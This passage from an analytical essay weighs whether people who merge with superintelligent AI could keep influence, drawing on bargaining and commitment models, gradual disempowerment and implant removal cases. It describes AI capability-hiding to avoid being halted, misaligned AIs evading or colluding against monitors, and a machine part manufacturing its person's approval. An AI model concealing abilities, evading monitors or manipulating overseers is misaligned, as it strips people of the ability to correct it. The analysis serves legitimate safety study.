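The outcome depends partly on the shape of growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that if two economies grow at the same steady percentage, neither gains on the other. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one pulls away. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has this size after t years:

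Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies that don't trade start at sizes 2 and 1. After four years they are at 10 and about 1.7, a ratio of 6 to 1. After 4.9 years they are at 100 and about 2, a ratio of 51 to 1. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can't describe the real world for long, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming. Trade weakens the effect, because smaller economies can combine into a larger bloc. Copying, which Forethought considers the best objection, also weakens it, because a follower can use inventions that the leader had to discover.

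Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. Forethought first expected capital to double only about once a year just after human-level AI, which would give everyone else nine years to react. It later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI software improved explosively first. It concludes that one company outgrowing the world is unlikely but plausible. So people might well have several machines to choose from when they merge, but afterwards a rival machine could help only those who were still able to switch.

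Cash protected sellers because the new owner couldn't take it back. Money from a superintelligence would be less safe, since its value would depend on the same property rights that a shareholding does. The best compensation might be something a person has already used, such as ten healthy years that they would otherwise have spent ill.

The ability to leave depends on how deep the merger is. A headband can simply be taken off, but someone whose brain is half circuits can't leave without dying, or at least losing half of their mind. Shallow mergers therefore protect people best, but they also do least to help them keep up with machines.

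### Restraint without an enforcer

The first premise may be too strong even if no court can help. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to leave people something. In the basic model, an AI wants zinc for making paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI's first choice is to steal the zinc and escape punishment, its second is to buy it, and its last is to steal it and be punished. If people can credibly threaten to cut off its electricity or computing power, it buys the zinc.

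Thompson then considers progressively weaker positions for humanity. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival, the AI limits what it takes so that they will stay. If they can't move either, a patient AI still lets them keep enough to go on working, as a sensible autocrat would, because it gets a share of whatever they produce. If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only enough to survive on, and the AI then does better by paying for goods before they are produced. People are worse off at each step, but Thompson holds that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted, beyond punishment and impossible to escape.

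The more an AI values future output, the more reason it has to keep people alive. As a rough example, suppose trapped people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take all 100 once, after which they produce nothing, or take 60 every year. The two options are equal if the AI values a unit next year at 40% of a unit this year, since 60 / (1 − 0.4) = 100. Above 40%, taking 60 a year is better, so even a fairly impatient AI would leave people alive and working.

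But this leaves out what the AI could do with the land and energy that people use. If it could make 500 units a year with them, it would prefer to take them, and patience would strengthen that preference. In an intelligence explosion, the 500 would grow every year while the 100 stayed roughly the same. Thompson's reasons for restraint are therefore strongest early on, while human work is still worth something to the machines. The first premise would be more accurate if it added that the weak party can also keep whatever the strong party would lose by taking. For a human part, that amount would shrink as its contribution shrank.

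### How far a machine resembles a buyer

In some ways a superintelligence would be a more dangerous partner than any company. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that companies consist of people, so they have human limits. A company can beat any individual at work that it can divide up, such as designing an aircraft. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would probably have done little better than its best player. A company also can't think faster than its staff. A superintelligence could think both better and faster than any person, and could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly.

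Companies also deal with governments, rivals and customers who are about as intelligent as they are, and their executives can go to prison. Even a ruthless company employs people who would refuse to destroy the world for its profits. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) similarly argues that the law could safely treat companies as persons because their decisions "ultimately reduce to human decisions". Carl Icahn treated TWA's flight attendants harshly, but he never had the power or the wish to harm people in general.

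*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* takes the opposite view. It argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human at the things they care about, and that they buy computers and hire analysts to become more so. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, had replied in conversation that no organisation is better than people at everything, and that skull size still limits its members' brains. The essay answers that an organisation's computers are part of it too. That answer has become stronger as AI does more of the work. But people ran almost all the large organisations that humanity has lived with, so that long experience provides little reassurance about organisations run by machines.

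Other differences make merging less dangerous than a takeover. A buyer has plans for the company, but the machine part might have no aims of its own, as with Kurzweil's digital neurons. The second premise would then fail, because there would be no stronger party inside the mind. The concern would instead be the manufacturer, and if people run it, they can be held to account through existing contracts, regulators and courts.

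The person's consent may also be real, whereas in a hostile takeover the target company's board has refused the offer. Nobody has to buy a headband, and a person who understood the risks might reasonably accept them. But consent didn't give Chrysler's shareholders lasting control, and it would mean less if people who refused to merge fell far behind. Each person might then do best to merge even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did, as with the offer for Unocal's shares.

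### Losing control without a hostile party

The uploads in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario lose control without any hostile machine, and people could lose control of a whole economy in the same way. A company that builds fishing boats might have a designer who loves the sea, workers with families to support, owners saving for retirement, and customers who want to catch fish to feed people. The company then replaces the designer with software, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an AI, and each change raises its profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Soon the company's best customers are other automated companies, which need boats to lay cables between data centres. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously while less and less of it served what people want. Some writers call this an ascended economy.

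A good objection is that every company began with somebody's money and wishes. Companies that sell to companies still have human customers at the end of the chain, and funds that own funds still have human savers, so the chain would stop serving people only by accident. But small accidents can add up over a long chain. If each of 50 links preserved 98% of the aims passed to it, and the errors compounded, only about 36% of the original aims would remain.

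A chain like this could also form inside one merged mind. Suppose a woman wants to spend more time with her grandchildren. Her machine part decides to earn the money for a house near them. To do so, it rents computing power, then sets up agents to protect the computing power and others to secure electricity for it. Twenty years later, nearly everything the merged mind does is about electricity. The machine part has never overruled her, and each step followed from her own wish. She could tell it to stop if she noticed what had happened and could follow its explanation of why stopping would be a mistake.

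Takeover law can protect people partly because a takeover, unlike a gradual loss of control, has a date on which control changes hands. Beren expects that people could still own most of an AI economy on paper after the systems running it had become too fast and complicated for them to direct, so they might irreversibly lose control long before the ownership figures showed anything wrong.

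## Whether a bargain struck at the merger would hold

A person who worries about losing control gradually could settle the terms before merging. If the machine part has aims of its own, the merger would be an agreement between two agents who want different things, and its terms could set how much each one's aims count. The agreement would protect the person only if both sides were able to make it and the machine part honoured it after becoming much stronger.

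### Trading and merging

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge. The computer engineer Wei Dai compared the costs of each in a mailing list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds others, because people inside a large company often pursue their own ends at its expense.

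Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this drawback. Two AIs, A and B, would build a third and hand over all their information and property to it. The successor would try to maximise a weighted average of their aims:

U = wA·UA + wB·UB

UA and UB are utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much A or B wants it. The weights wA and wB add up to 1. Suppose A has a weight of 0.7 and B has 0.3. A plan worth 10 to A and 40 to B scores 19, while a plan worth 20 to A and 10 to B scores 17. The successor chooses the first plan. A prefers the second and has more weight, but the difference between the plans matters three times as much to B.

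A and B would need to check the successor's aims only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, and concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The formula appears in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group and all its members follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a geometric reason for a closely related result. Each plan can be plotted as a point by its value to A and its value to B. The points fill a shape with no dents, because the parties can always toss a coin between two plans. On the shape's outer edge, neither side can gain unless the other loses, and every plan on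 that edge maximizes the weighted sum of the two values for some pair of weights.

### How bargaining strength sets the weights

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. As Critch points out, a successor that served only A would also be efficient, since nobody could help B without hurting A. A weight also means nothing until the parties agree on units. If B multiplied all its numbers by ten, the same weight would count for ten times as much.

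The parties would have to bargain over the weights, and the result would depend on what each could get without a deal. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. If talks fail, the two sides fight, which destroys 20 units and leaves the human with 5 and the machine with 75. A deal saves those 20, and if they split the saving equally, the human gets 15 and the machine 85. If each side values every doubling of its resources equally, a successor with weights of 0.15 and 0.85 would produce this division. A machine that was more patient or quicker to commit might keep nearly all of the saving and leave the human with little more than 5.

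Now suppose the human had 20 units before the machine existed. Both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but it leaves the human worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni (2026) makes this point with a formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and a strong opponent can push that below what the weaker side used to have. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people and can't be hurt by them will give them at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it could produce 95% as much without them, they can't get more than 5% of the resources, however well they negotiate.

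### Why a person may be unable to join such a deal

To build the successor, somebody has to write down both sides' aims. Critch notes that people find it very hard to specify their aims to a machine, and suggests letting the machine learn them, for example by watching what the person does. This is a reasonable way to build an assistant, but in a negotiation it would let the machine define the aims of the person it is bargaining with. The person would also have a reason to mislead the machine by exaggerating how well they could manage without a deal, so that their aims got a larger weight.

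The parties also have to inspect the successor, and perhaps each other. A brain interface would help the machine part read the person, but not the other way round. An ordinary person would have to rely on experts or another AI to judge whether the successor had the agreed aims.

AIs might find this difficult too. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Jonathan Paulson objects that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so saying they could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could. Paulson writes that AIs reading each other's code sounds like humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could run a copy of its partner to see how it behaves, but containing the copy would be as hard for the AI as it would be for people.

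Dai replied that AIs could merge without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values were a compromise. Dai expects this to be far easier for them than the closest human equivalent, having and raising children together. Dai also expects AIs that improve themselves to end up with explicit, stable values, because these make an AI harder to manipulate. Both replies are plausible, but they concern AIs that are better at understanding minds than anyone is today. For present systems, Paulson's comparison with MRI scans seems about right. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that showing one's code is a weak commitment if the other side can't inspect all of it, or if the owner can change it afterwards.

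If AIs learn to merge while people can't, people could end up worse off than if nobody could. Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live comfortably among much more capable robots, as retirees do in a foreign country, if the robots kept peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. Dai answered in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged AIs would no longer need law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also argued that an AI that humans can correct or switch off seemingly couldn't merge with one that they can't. A machine part that had to obey its human part might likewise find no partners to merge with, which would give it, or its manufacturer, a reason to weaken that duty.

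### When a weighted sum isn't enough

Two months after the first message, Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found cases in which sensible AIs would refuse to merge on these terms. In one, an AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither places any value on a smaller share, so no compromise satisfies both. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the harder goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

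The two AIs could solve the problem by tossing a fair coin before building the successor, which would give each about an even chance. But a person who did this would face a 50% chance that the joint mind ignored their aims. Human aims may also often be harder to achieve. If it is easier to build more computers than to make a family happy, a weighted sum could favour building computers even when the person had half the weight.

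Dai's other case involves a disagreement about facts. Two AIs find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs a dollar, and both AIs value a dollar at 2 units and the contents of the safe at 3. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than the 2 it would spend. If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a 45% chance. It then expects to gain 1.35 from trying either one, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Both AIs would foresee this too and stay separate.

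### How weight moves to the better predictor

Critch worked out that a successor whose founders disagree about facts must judge how well a plan serves each founder by that founder's own beliefs. It must also give more weight over time to the founder whose beliefs better predict what the successor observes.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can't carry it out, because it would divide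 the cake the same way whatever colour it saw.

In general, the ratio of the two weights after a series of observations is:

new ratio = starting ratio × (probability one side's beliefs gave to what happened ÷ probability the other side's beliefs gave to it)

Suppose a human and a machine begin with equal weights, and their successor then makes ten observations. If the machine assigned each observation a probability of 0.9 and the human assigned each 0.5, the ratio of human to machine weight becomes (0.5 ÷ 0.9)^10, or about 0.0028, so the human's weight is about 0.3%.

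| Observations | Human weight | Machine weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Even if the human had begun with 90% of the weight, ten observations would still have reduced it to about 2.5%. The joint mind now gives the human's aims little weight because the human was worse at predicting events, even though those aims haven't changed and nobody has broken the agreement.

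Both sides could accept such terms because, beforehand, each expects to win. Suppose the human thinks that each observation is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and that the machine is therefore overconfident. The human then expects about half of the machine's ten predictions to fail. The machine had given each failure a probability of only 0.1, so after five successes and five failures the human would hold 99.4% of the weight. The machine expects nine of its predictions to succeed, which would leave the human with about 2.5%. If they refuse the terms, each side gives up something that it expects to gain.

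The result depends on strong assumptions. Both parties must know exactly what policy the successor will follow. They must also know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their own in response, so talking can't settle their disagreement. The successor must be able to randomise between plans and must know both utility functions. Critch also leaves out what each party would get without a deal, so the result doesn't determine which starting weights they would accept.

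Critch's result assumes lasting disagreement, which the person can avoid. Someone who realises that the machine predicts better can adopt its forecasts, and if the two then agree about everything the successor will observe, they have nothing left to bet on. The weights stay at their starting values, and the successor maximises Harsanyi's fixed sum. The risk is therefore mainly to people who insist on their own judgement against a much better forecaster.

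But deferring has drawbacks too. Critch expects that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for information, so a machine that knew more could demand weight for its forecasts. The person would also have to trust those forecasts, and Critch warns that parties may have reasons to misstate their beliefs. A machine that wanted more weight could encourage the person to bet on a mistaken opinion. The person could insist on fixed weights instead, but by their own beliefs they would lose something, as Alice and Bob would if they settled for 20 each. It might be sensible to accept that loss in order to keep their weight.

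### Why the stronger side can't promise restraint

Setting the weights at the merger helps only if they stay fixed afterwards. Once the machine part had become much stronger, it could ask for better terms, and the person might have to accept. Political scientists have studied this problem in relations between countries, where there is also no higher authority to enforce agreements.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why countries fight when war is destructive and there should therefore always be a settlement that both sides prefer. One kind of war happens, he argues, because a country whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to use its greater power later. The declining country may then fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

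Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, restates the model in a form that is easy to work through. Suppose two sides share 100 units a year. A fight would destroy 20% of each year's total and give the winner the rest. The declining side would have a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now would give it an average of 48 units a year. If it waits, its chance falls to 30%. The rising side, with a 70% chance, can then demand at least 56 units a year, leaving the declining side at most 44. Since 48 is more than 44, a declining side that cares about the long run should fight now. Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 50 each, but the rising side can't bind itself to that.

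If the declining side's chance fell only to 40%, it could keep 52 by waiting, so it would have no reason to fight. Powell shows that peaceful deals fail when power shifts faster than a limit roughly equal to what a deal saves. In the example, a deal saves 20 units a year. The larger shift moves 24 units a year from one side to the other, and the smaller moves 16.

For someone considering a merger, fighting could mean refusing to merge or joining others to stop the machine's further development. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the machine, and they do so when they expect its later terms to be worse for them than the present ones, even if some later division would have made both sides better off. To choose well, they need to know how strong the machine is about to become. But Mohseni finds that under certain conditions every highly capable AI will hide its ability, whether or not its aims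 are good, because it expects that people would otherwise halt it.

None of this requires bad intentions. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, rather than an attack. A machine part could sincerely intend to keep its word on the day of the merger and still ask for new terms ten years later, when it would lose nothing if the human part refused.

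A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A person who lets a machine write to their brain makes a concession of this kind, because the access makes every later demand harder to resist. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives two other examples: an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets people turn it off. Any compromise over either changes how strong the two sides will be in the next round of bargaining.

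Merging gradually might not avoid the problem. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the sides divide territory, and holding more of it makes a side stronger. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight. But each new demand leaves the weaker side indifferent between fighting and giving in, so it keeps giving in and getting weaker. Someone who moved from a headband to an implant and then to artificial brain tissue might likewise never reach a step worth refusing.

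Fearon's argument explains why such promises lack credibility better than it predicts what people will do. Fearon doubts that fear of a growing rival was enough to start the First World War, although it made German leaders more willing to risk war. Goldstein applies the model to AI but deliberately considers only systems about as powerful as people. Bargaining models no longer apply to a vastly stronger machine, because it would lose almost nothing in a conflict.

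### Possible remedies

Dai's successor is the most promising remedy because it removes the party that would want to renegotiate. If both sides hand everything over to a third agent whose aims they have verified and nobody can change, only that agent gets stronger afterwards, and it keeps serving the agreed sum of the two sides' aims.

The proposal fits a merger between two programs better than one between a person and a machine. A program can transfer all it has and shut down, while a person who merges presumably hopes to go on living. If the existing machine part runs the joint mind, there is no third agent, and the stronger party controls whether the bargain is kept. Whoever hands over their property first is also exposed until the other side does the same.

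If engineers did build a separate successor, its aims would have to stay the same through every later improvement, including ones nobody foresaw when the successor was first checked. The engineers would also have to check how it adjusts the weights, because a successor with unchangeable aims that followed Critch's rule could still reduce the human's weight to 0.3%, as agreed.

A permanent bargain would also prevent anyone from correcting the successor if engineers had made a small error in recording the person's aims, or if the person later came to want something else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments by AI systems can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion easier. A clause that let the person amend their aims would allow corrections, but it would also give the successor a reason to influence the amendments, unless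 its designers had made it indifferent to them.

Fearon suggests that the rising side could instead give away some of the sources of its new strength. In the 18th and 19th centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, partly for this reason. A machine part could similarly transfer computing hardware to the person's sole control, or accept a limit on its own growth. Transferring hardware could work while the machine part's strength comes from hardware, but it can't transfer its intelligence in the same way. A limit on its growth would leave the merged person behind less restrained rivals.

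The rising side could also compensate the declining side in advance. In the example with 100 units a year, it could offer all of the first year's units. The declining side would gain 52 units compared with fighting and then lose 4 every year, so the initial gain would cover 13 years of losses. That might satisfy someone who expects to live for another ten years, but many people want to merge so that they can live much longer.

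A trusted third party could hold both sides to the deal. Dai proposed this for minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own aims, and noticed that it fails when only two groups are left, because nobody remains to be the third party. Mohseni objects more generally that once people have lost their bargaining strength, the enforcer is either another AI, whose own attitude to people then matters, or a constraint inside the machine, which is a form of alignment. Mohseni therefore recommends building enforcement mechanisms while people can still stop the machine's development, since any mechanism built later would itself depend on a bargain with a stronger machine.

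Even a well-enforced agreement would leave many questions open, and whichever part ran the joint mind would decide them. A successor that understood what the person wanted and cared about it would decide them well, but so would a separate AI with the same aims.

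## Conditions under which merged people could keep influence

No bargain can settle every question in advance, so merged people would need protection that continues after the merger. Six conditions might provide it, each guarding against a different loss.

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A machine part aligned in its own right | It decides whatever the person left open to suit other aims |
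| A decision that only the human part can make | The joint mind stops consulting the person |
| An enforcer the merged agent can't overpower | The machine part breaks its agreements at no cost |
| Personal control over the device and its updates | The manufacturer changes the machine part or abandons it |
| The ability to separate again | A person who regrets merging is stuck |
| Limits on unmerged rivals | People who wait for the human part fall behind those who don't |

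A condition is necessary if merged people can't have influence without it, and sufficient if it would secure their influence by itself.

### A machine part aligned in its own right

An aligned machine part comes closest to being sufficient, because it would use whatever freedom it had on the person's behalf. But it must also accept correction. A machine part that served a perfect record of a woman's values at 40 would ignore her if she changed her mind at 60. Mohseni proves a related result for people and AI in general, that people who value being able to correct an AI end up better off than before AI existed only if the AI cares about them enough to accept correction. This holds even if the AI's own goals are modest and easy to satisfy.

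So far only simple devices have met the condition, such as the cursor copilot, which had no goals that could compete with its user's. For general-purpose models, METR's reviewers found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

Alignment would also have to last while companies copied, updated and replaced machine parts. In Mohseni's model, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned versions leave people a share and misaligned versions leave them nothing, so misaligned versions spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as that share. Suppose aligned versions leave people 10%. If monitors catch a misaligned version 30% of the time and take half of what it has, the expected penalty is 15%, and misaligned versions die out. If misaligned versions learn to hide and monitors catch only 10% of them, the expected penalty falls to 5% and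 misaligned versions take over.

Using AIs as the monitors makes this less stable, because misaligned monitors don't report their own kind. With the original 30% detection rate, the tipping point is:

1 − 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.3) = 1/3

The honest monitors catch enough of the misaligned AIs if fewer than a third of the AIs are misaligned, but above that share they catch too few and the misaligned AIs win.

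Merged people can keep influence for a while without alignment, because the machine part has selfish reasons to give way as long as it needs the person or has reason to fear what others might do to it. In Mohseni's model, alignment becomes necessary once neither reason remains, and anyone who merges with a superintelligence should expect that to happen eventually.

### A decision that only the human part can make

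Engineers could try to keep the machine part dependent on the person by building it so that some actions can't happen without the person's approval. These might include any change to the machine part's software, any signal written to the brain, or any spending above a set amount.

The merged mind's need for the person has to be hard to get around. Cells have kept their mitochondria for well over a billion years because they depend on them, but Mohseni points to a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the essential work they did. A merged mind might likewise find another way to get approval, for example by predicting what the person would say and treating the prediction as the person's answer.

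The decision also has to require that particular person. Suppose a law requires a human to approve every large transaction, but any human can do it. Merged agents could then buy approval from whoever charged least and asked the fewest questions, which would leave the person inside the merged mind with almost no bargaining power. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from several identical groups of people, each group receives only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

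Even an exclusive right to decide can become a formality. British monarchs still approve every new law, but none has refused since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority over AI after losing effective influence, which it defines as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. A merged person who approves updates they can't understand has none of these abilities, even if nothing happens without their approval.

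*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could reach this point without malice. They treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions, so people lose the skill to make those decisions and eventually can no longer challenge them. Merged people could slow this down by making some decisions unaided, as airline pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot to stay in practice.

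The most useful decisions to reserve for the person are probably simple ones, such as whether to stop. Stopping takes one bit of information, which even a slow brain can supply in time if it has noticed the problem. But a machine part that can write to the brain might produce the approval it needs, and one that can't may still choose what the person is told. Reserving a decision therefore helps but isn't enough. It also isn't necessary if the machine part is aligned, because it would then listen to the person without being forced to.

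### An enforcer the merged agent can't overpower

Robin Hanson thinks good law matters much more than aligned machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where people valued their skills, goods were cheap, and they had little reason to fear robbery or violence. They wouldn't look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or study surveys of its citizens' values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about whether anyone needed their skills, but just as much about prices and safety.

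Hanson applies the same reasoning to robots. While robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be capable and law-abiding, since such robots will make better trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people could retire on income from their property, which would be protected by the same law that robots use among themselves. On this view, a merged person would need a court to enforce the machine part's agreements, but wouldn't need the machine part to share their values.

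There is good evidence that law can protect the property of weak people. Most retired people couldn't defend their savings by force, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the observation that younger people could in principle band together and take their wealth, but don't.

Readers of Hanson's essay raised two good objections. One argued that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would need effective ways to keep any single power from taking over. Another asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too.

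People could also lose almost everything without anyone breaking the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much cleverer machines could talk people into a series of legal trades that left them with almost nothing, or sell them addictive products. The machine part of a merged mind could do this especially well, because it would know the person's weaknesses and might help form their judgement of each trade.

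*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. The second, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that institutions can't function without people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. States extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

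States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. They can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect if it generates most tax revenue and replaces officials and soldiers. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the decisions. If the state shared out the wealth, people would be comfortable but dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

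This weakens the comparison with retirement. Retired people live under laws that younger people enforce, and those younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have neither of these reasons to respect those laws.

Institutions protect some people whom they don't need, including many severely disabled people, because others care about them and have a say. Legal protection might therefore continue after people are no longer economically needed, if enough people with power wanted it to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to act together.

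Merging might make people productive again without preserving their influence. A state would need merged agents for their work and taxes, but if the machine part did the work, the state would have a reason to keep the merged agent running and no particular reason to ask what its human part wanted.

The enforcer must also stay strong relative to the machine. In Mohseni's model, a selfish AI will leave people at most what it would lose without their cooperation, plus what the enforcer could destroy if the AI refused a deal. Suppose the AI could produce 90% as much without people, and the enforcer could destroy 15% of its full output. The AI would then accept leaving people up to 25% of all resources. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and the enforcer gets no stronger, the same damage is 1.5% of its output, and the limit falls to 11.5%. If the AI then stops needing people altogether,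 the limit falls to 1.5%.

One way to keep the enforcer strong is to build it from AI as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal for many AIs of roughly equal ability to police each other. Another proposal is a chain in which people check an AI slightly cleverer than they are, that AI checks a slightly cleverer one, and so on. The chain fails if any person or AI in it misjudges the next AI. A community of AIs fails if most of them have bad aims, since they could unite against people instead of against the AIs that misbehave. Both proposals require someone to build trustworthy AIs first.

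Enforcers have restrained people and companies many times, but never anything much more intelligent than themselves. A person with a well-aligned machine part could keep influence without an enforcer. But a guarantee in the form of an enforceable right requires one, because a right that nobody can enforce depends on the machine part being well aligned.

### Control over the device and its updates

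People with implants have to deal with the companies that make them long before anyone has to restrain a superintelligence. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed a woman with epilepsy over six years about an implant that predicted seizures. She said it made her more able to act and gave her a greater sense of continuity. After she had lived with it for three years, its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, having spent $70 million on the technology and the trial. Surgeons removed the implant because the company could no longer help if the battery failed or the site became infected. She reported lasting trauma from losing it. According to Gilbert and colleagues, this was the first reported case of its kind.

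The patient agreed to the operation, but Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) still call the removal non-voluntary in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, presumably because she had no good alternative. They analyse the case on theories that count a device as part of the mind, as Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook, and on theories that don't. They also note a gap in regulation about what companies and researchers owe patients when a trial ends.

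Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants while people still had them in their eyes. More than 350 people had received its Argus II, and the company began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when, changing trains in a New York subway station, she heard a few beeps as she was about to go down some stairs. The patches of light and dark that helped her find her way then vanished.

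Both devices had been useful, but what happened to the people who relied on them depended on the makers' finances. Neither device had aims of its own, so aligning the machine part wouldn't have prevented the harm.

A working device can also affect how much control a person feels they have. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, studied six patients whose implants advised them about their condition. Some felt more in control, while others felt distress and a loss of control. Six people are too few to show how common each reaction is, but their differences suggest that an implant won't necessarily feel like part of its user.

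The law so far does more to protect brain data than to give people control of their devices. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes headsets that read brain signals, to delete data it had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought.

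*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) says that intrusive sensing and stimulation of the brain threaten cognitive liberty (freedom over one's own mind) and psychological continuity, as well as privacy. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found growing recognition that existing law may not adequately address the risks of removing implants. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights over a device and the AI that runs it after the device becomes part of someone's body. It also warns that some future devices may operate without any user control.

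To keep real control, a merged person would probably need the right to refuse updates, a copy of the software that an independent engineer could maintain, and money set aside for repairs in case the manufacturer failed. This would be expensive. Refusing every update would also leave old security flaws in place, and accepting updates without understanding them would give control back to the manufacturer.

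Owning the implant wouldn't be enough if most of the machine part ran in the manufacturer's data centre. Uploads would be in an even weaker position, because their whole minds would run there. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres, a critic of the merge, asks who will own the computers on which digital minds exist. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that anyone who seized an upload's hardware could replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker.

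Merged people need control over the device to keep their influence, unless whoever controls it can be trusted indefinitely. That control isn't enough on its own, because a person could own every chip and still be unable to restrain the machine part running on those chips.

### The ability to separate again

Being able to leave limits the harm a bad merger can do. It can also improve the merger, because a manufacturer that wants to keep its customers has a reason to treat them well. The threat to leave has less effect on the machine part, which might lose nothing by separation or might even work faster alone.

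Today's devices mostly meet this condition. People can take off a headband, and surgeons can remove many implants. But the woman with epilepsy suffered lasting harm after losing a device that only warned her of seizures. People who had relied on a machine part for decades, and had let their own memory and judgement lapse, would probably suffer much more, and could find its removal unbearable even if they were free to choose it.

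Her case also shows that the right to separate has to belong to the person alone. If the manufacturer can also end the merger, it can threaten to do so, and the threat grows as the person becomes more dependent. A contract could let the person leave at any time and require the company to support the device for the rest of their life. Few companies could credibly promise that without setting money aside.

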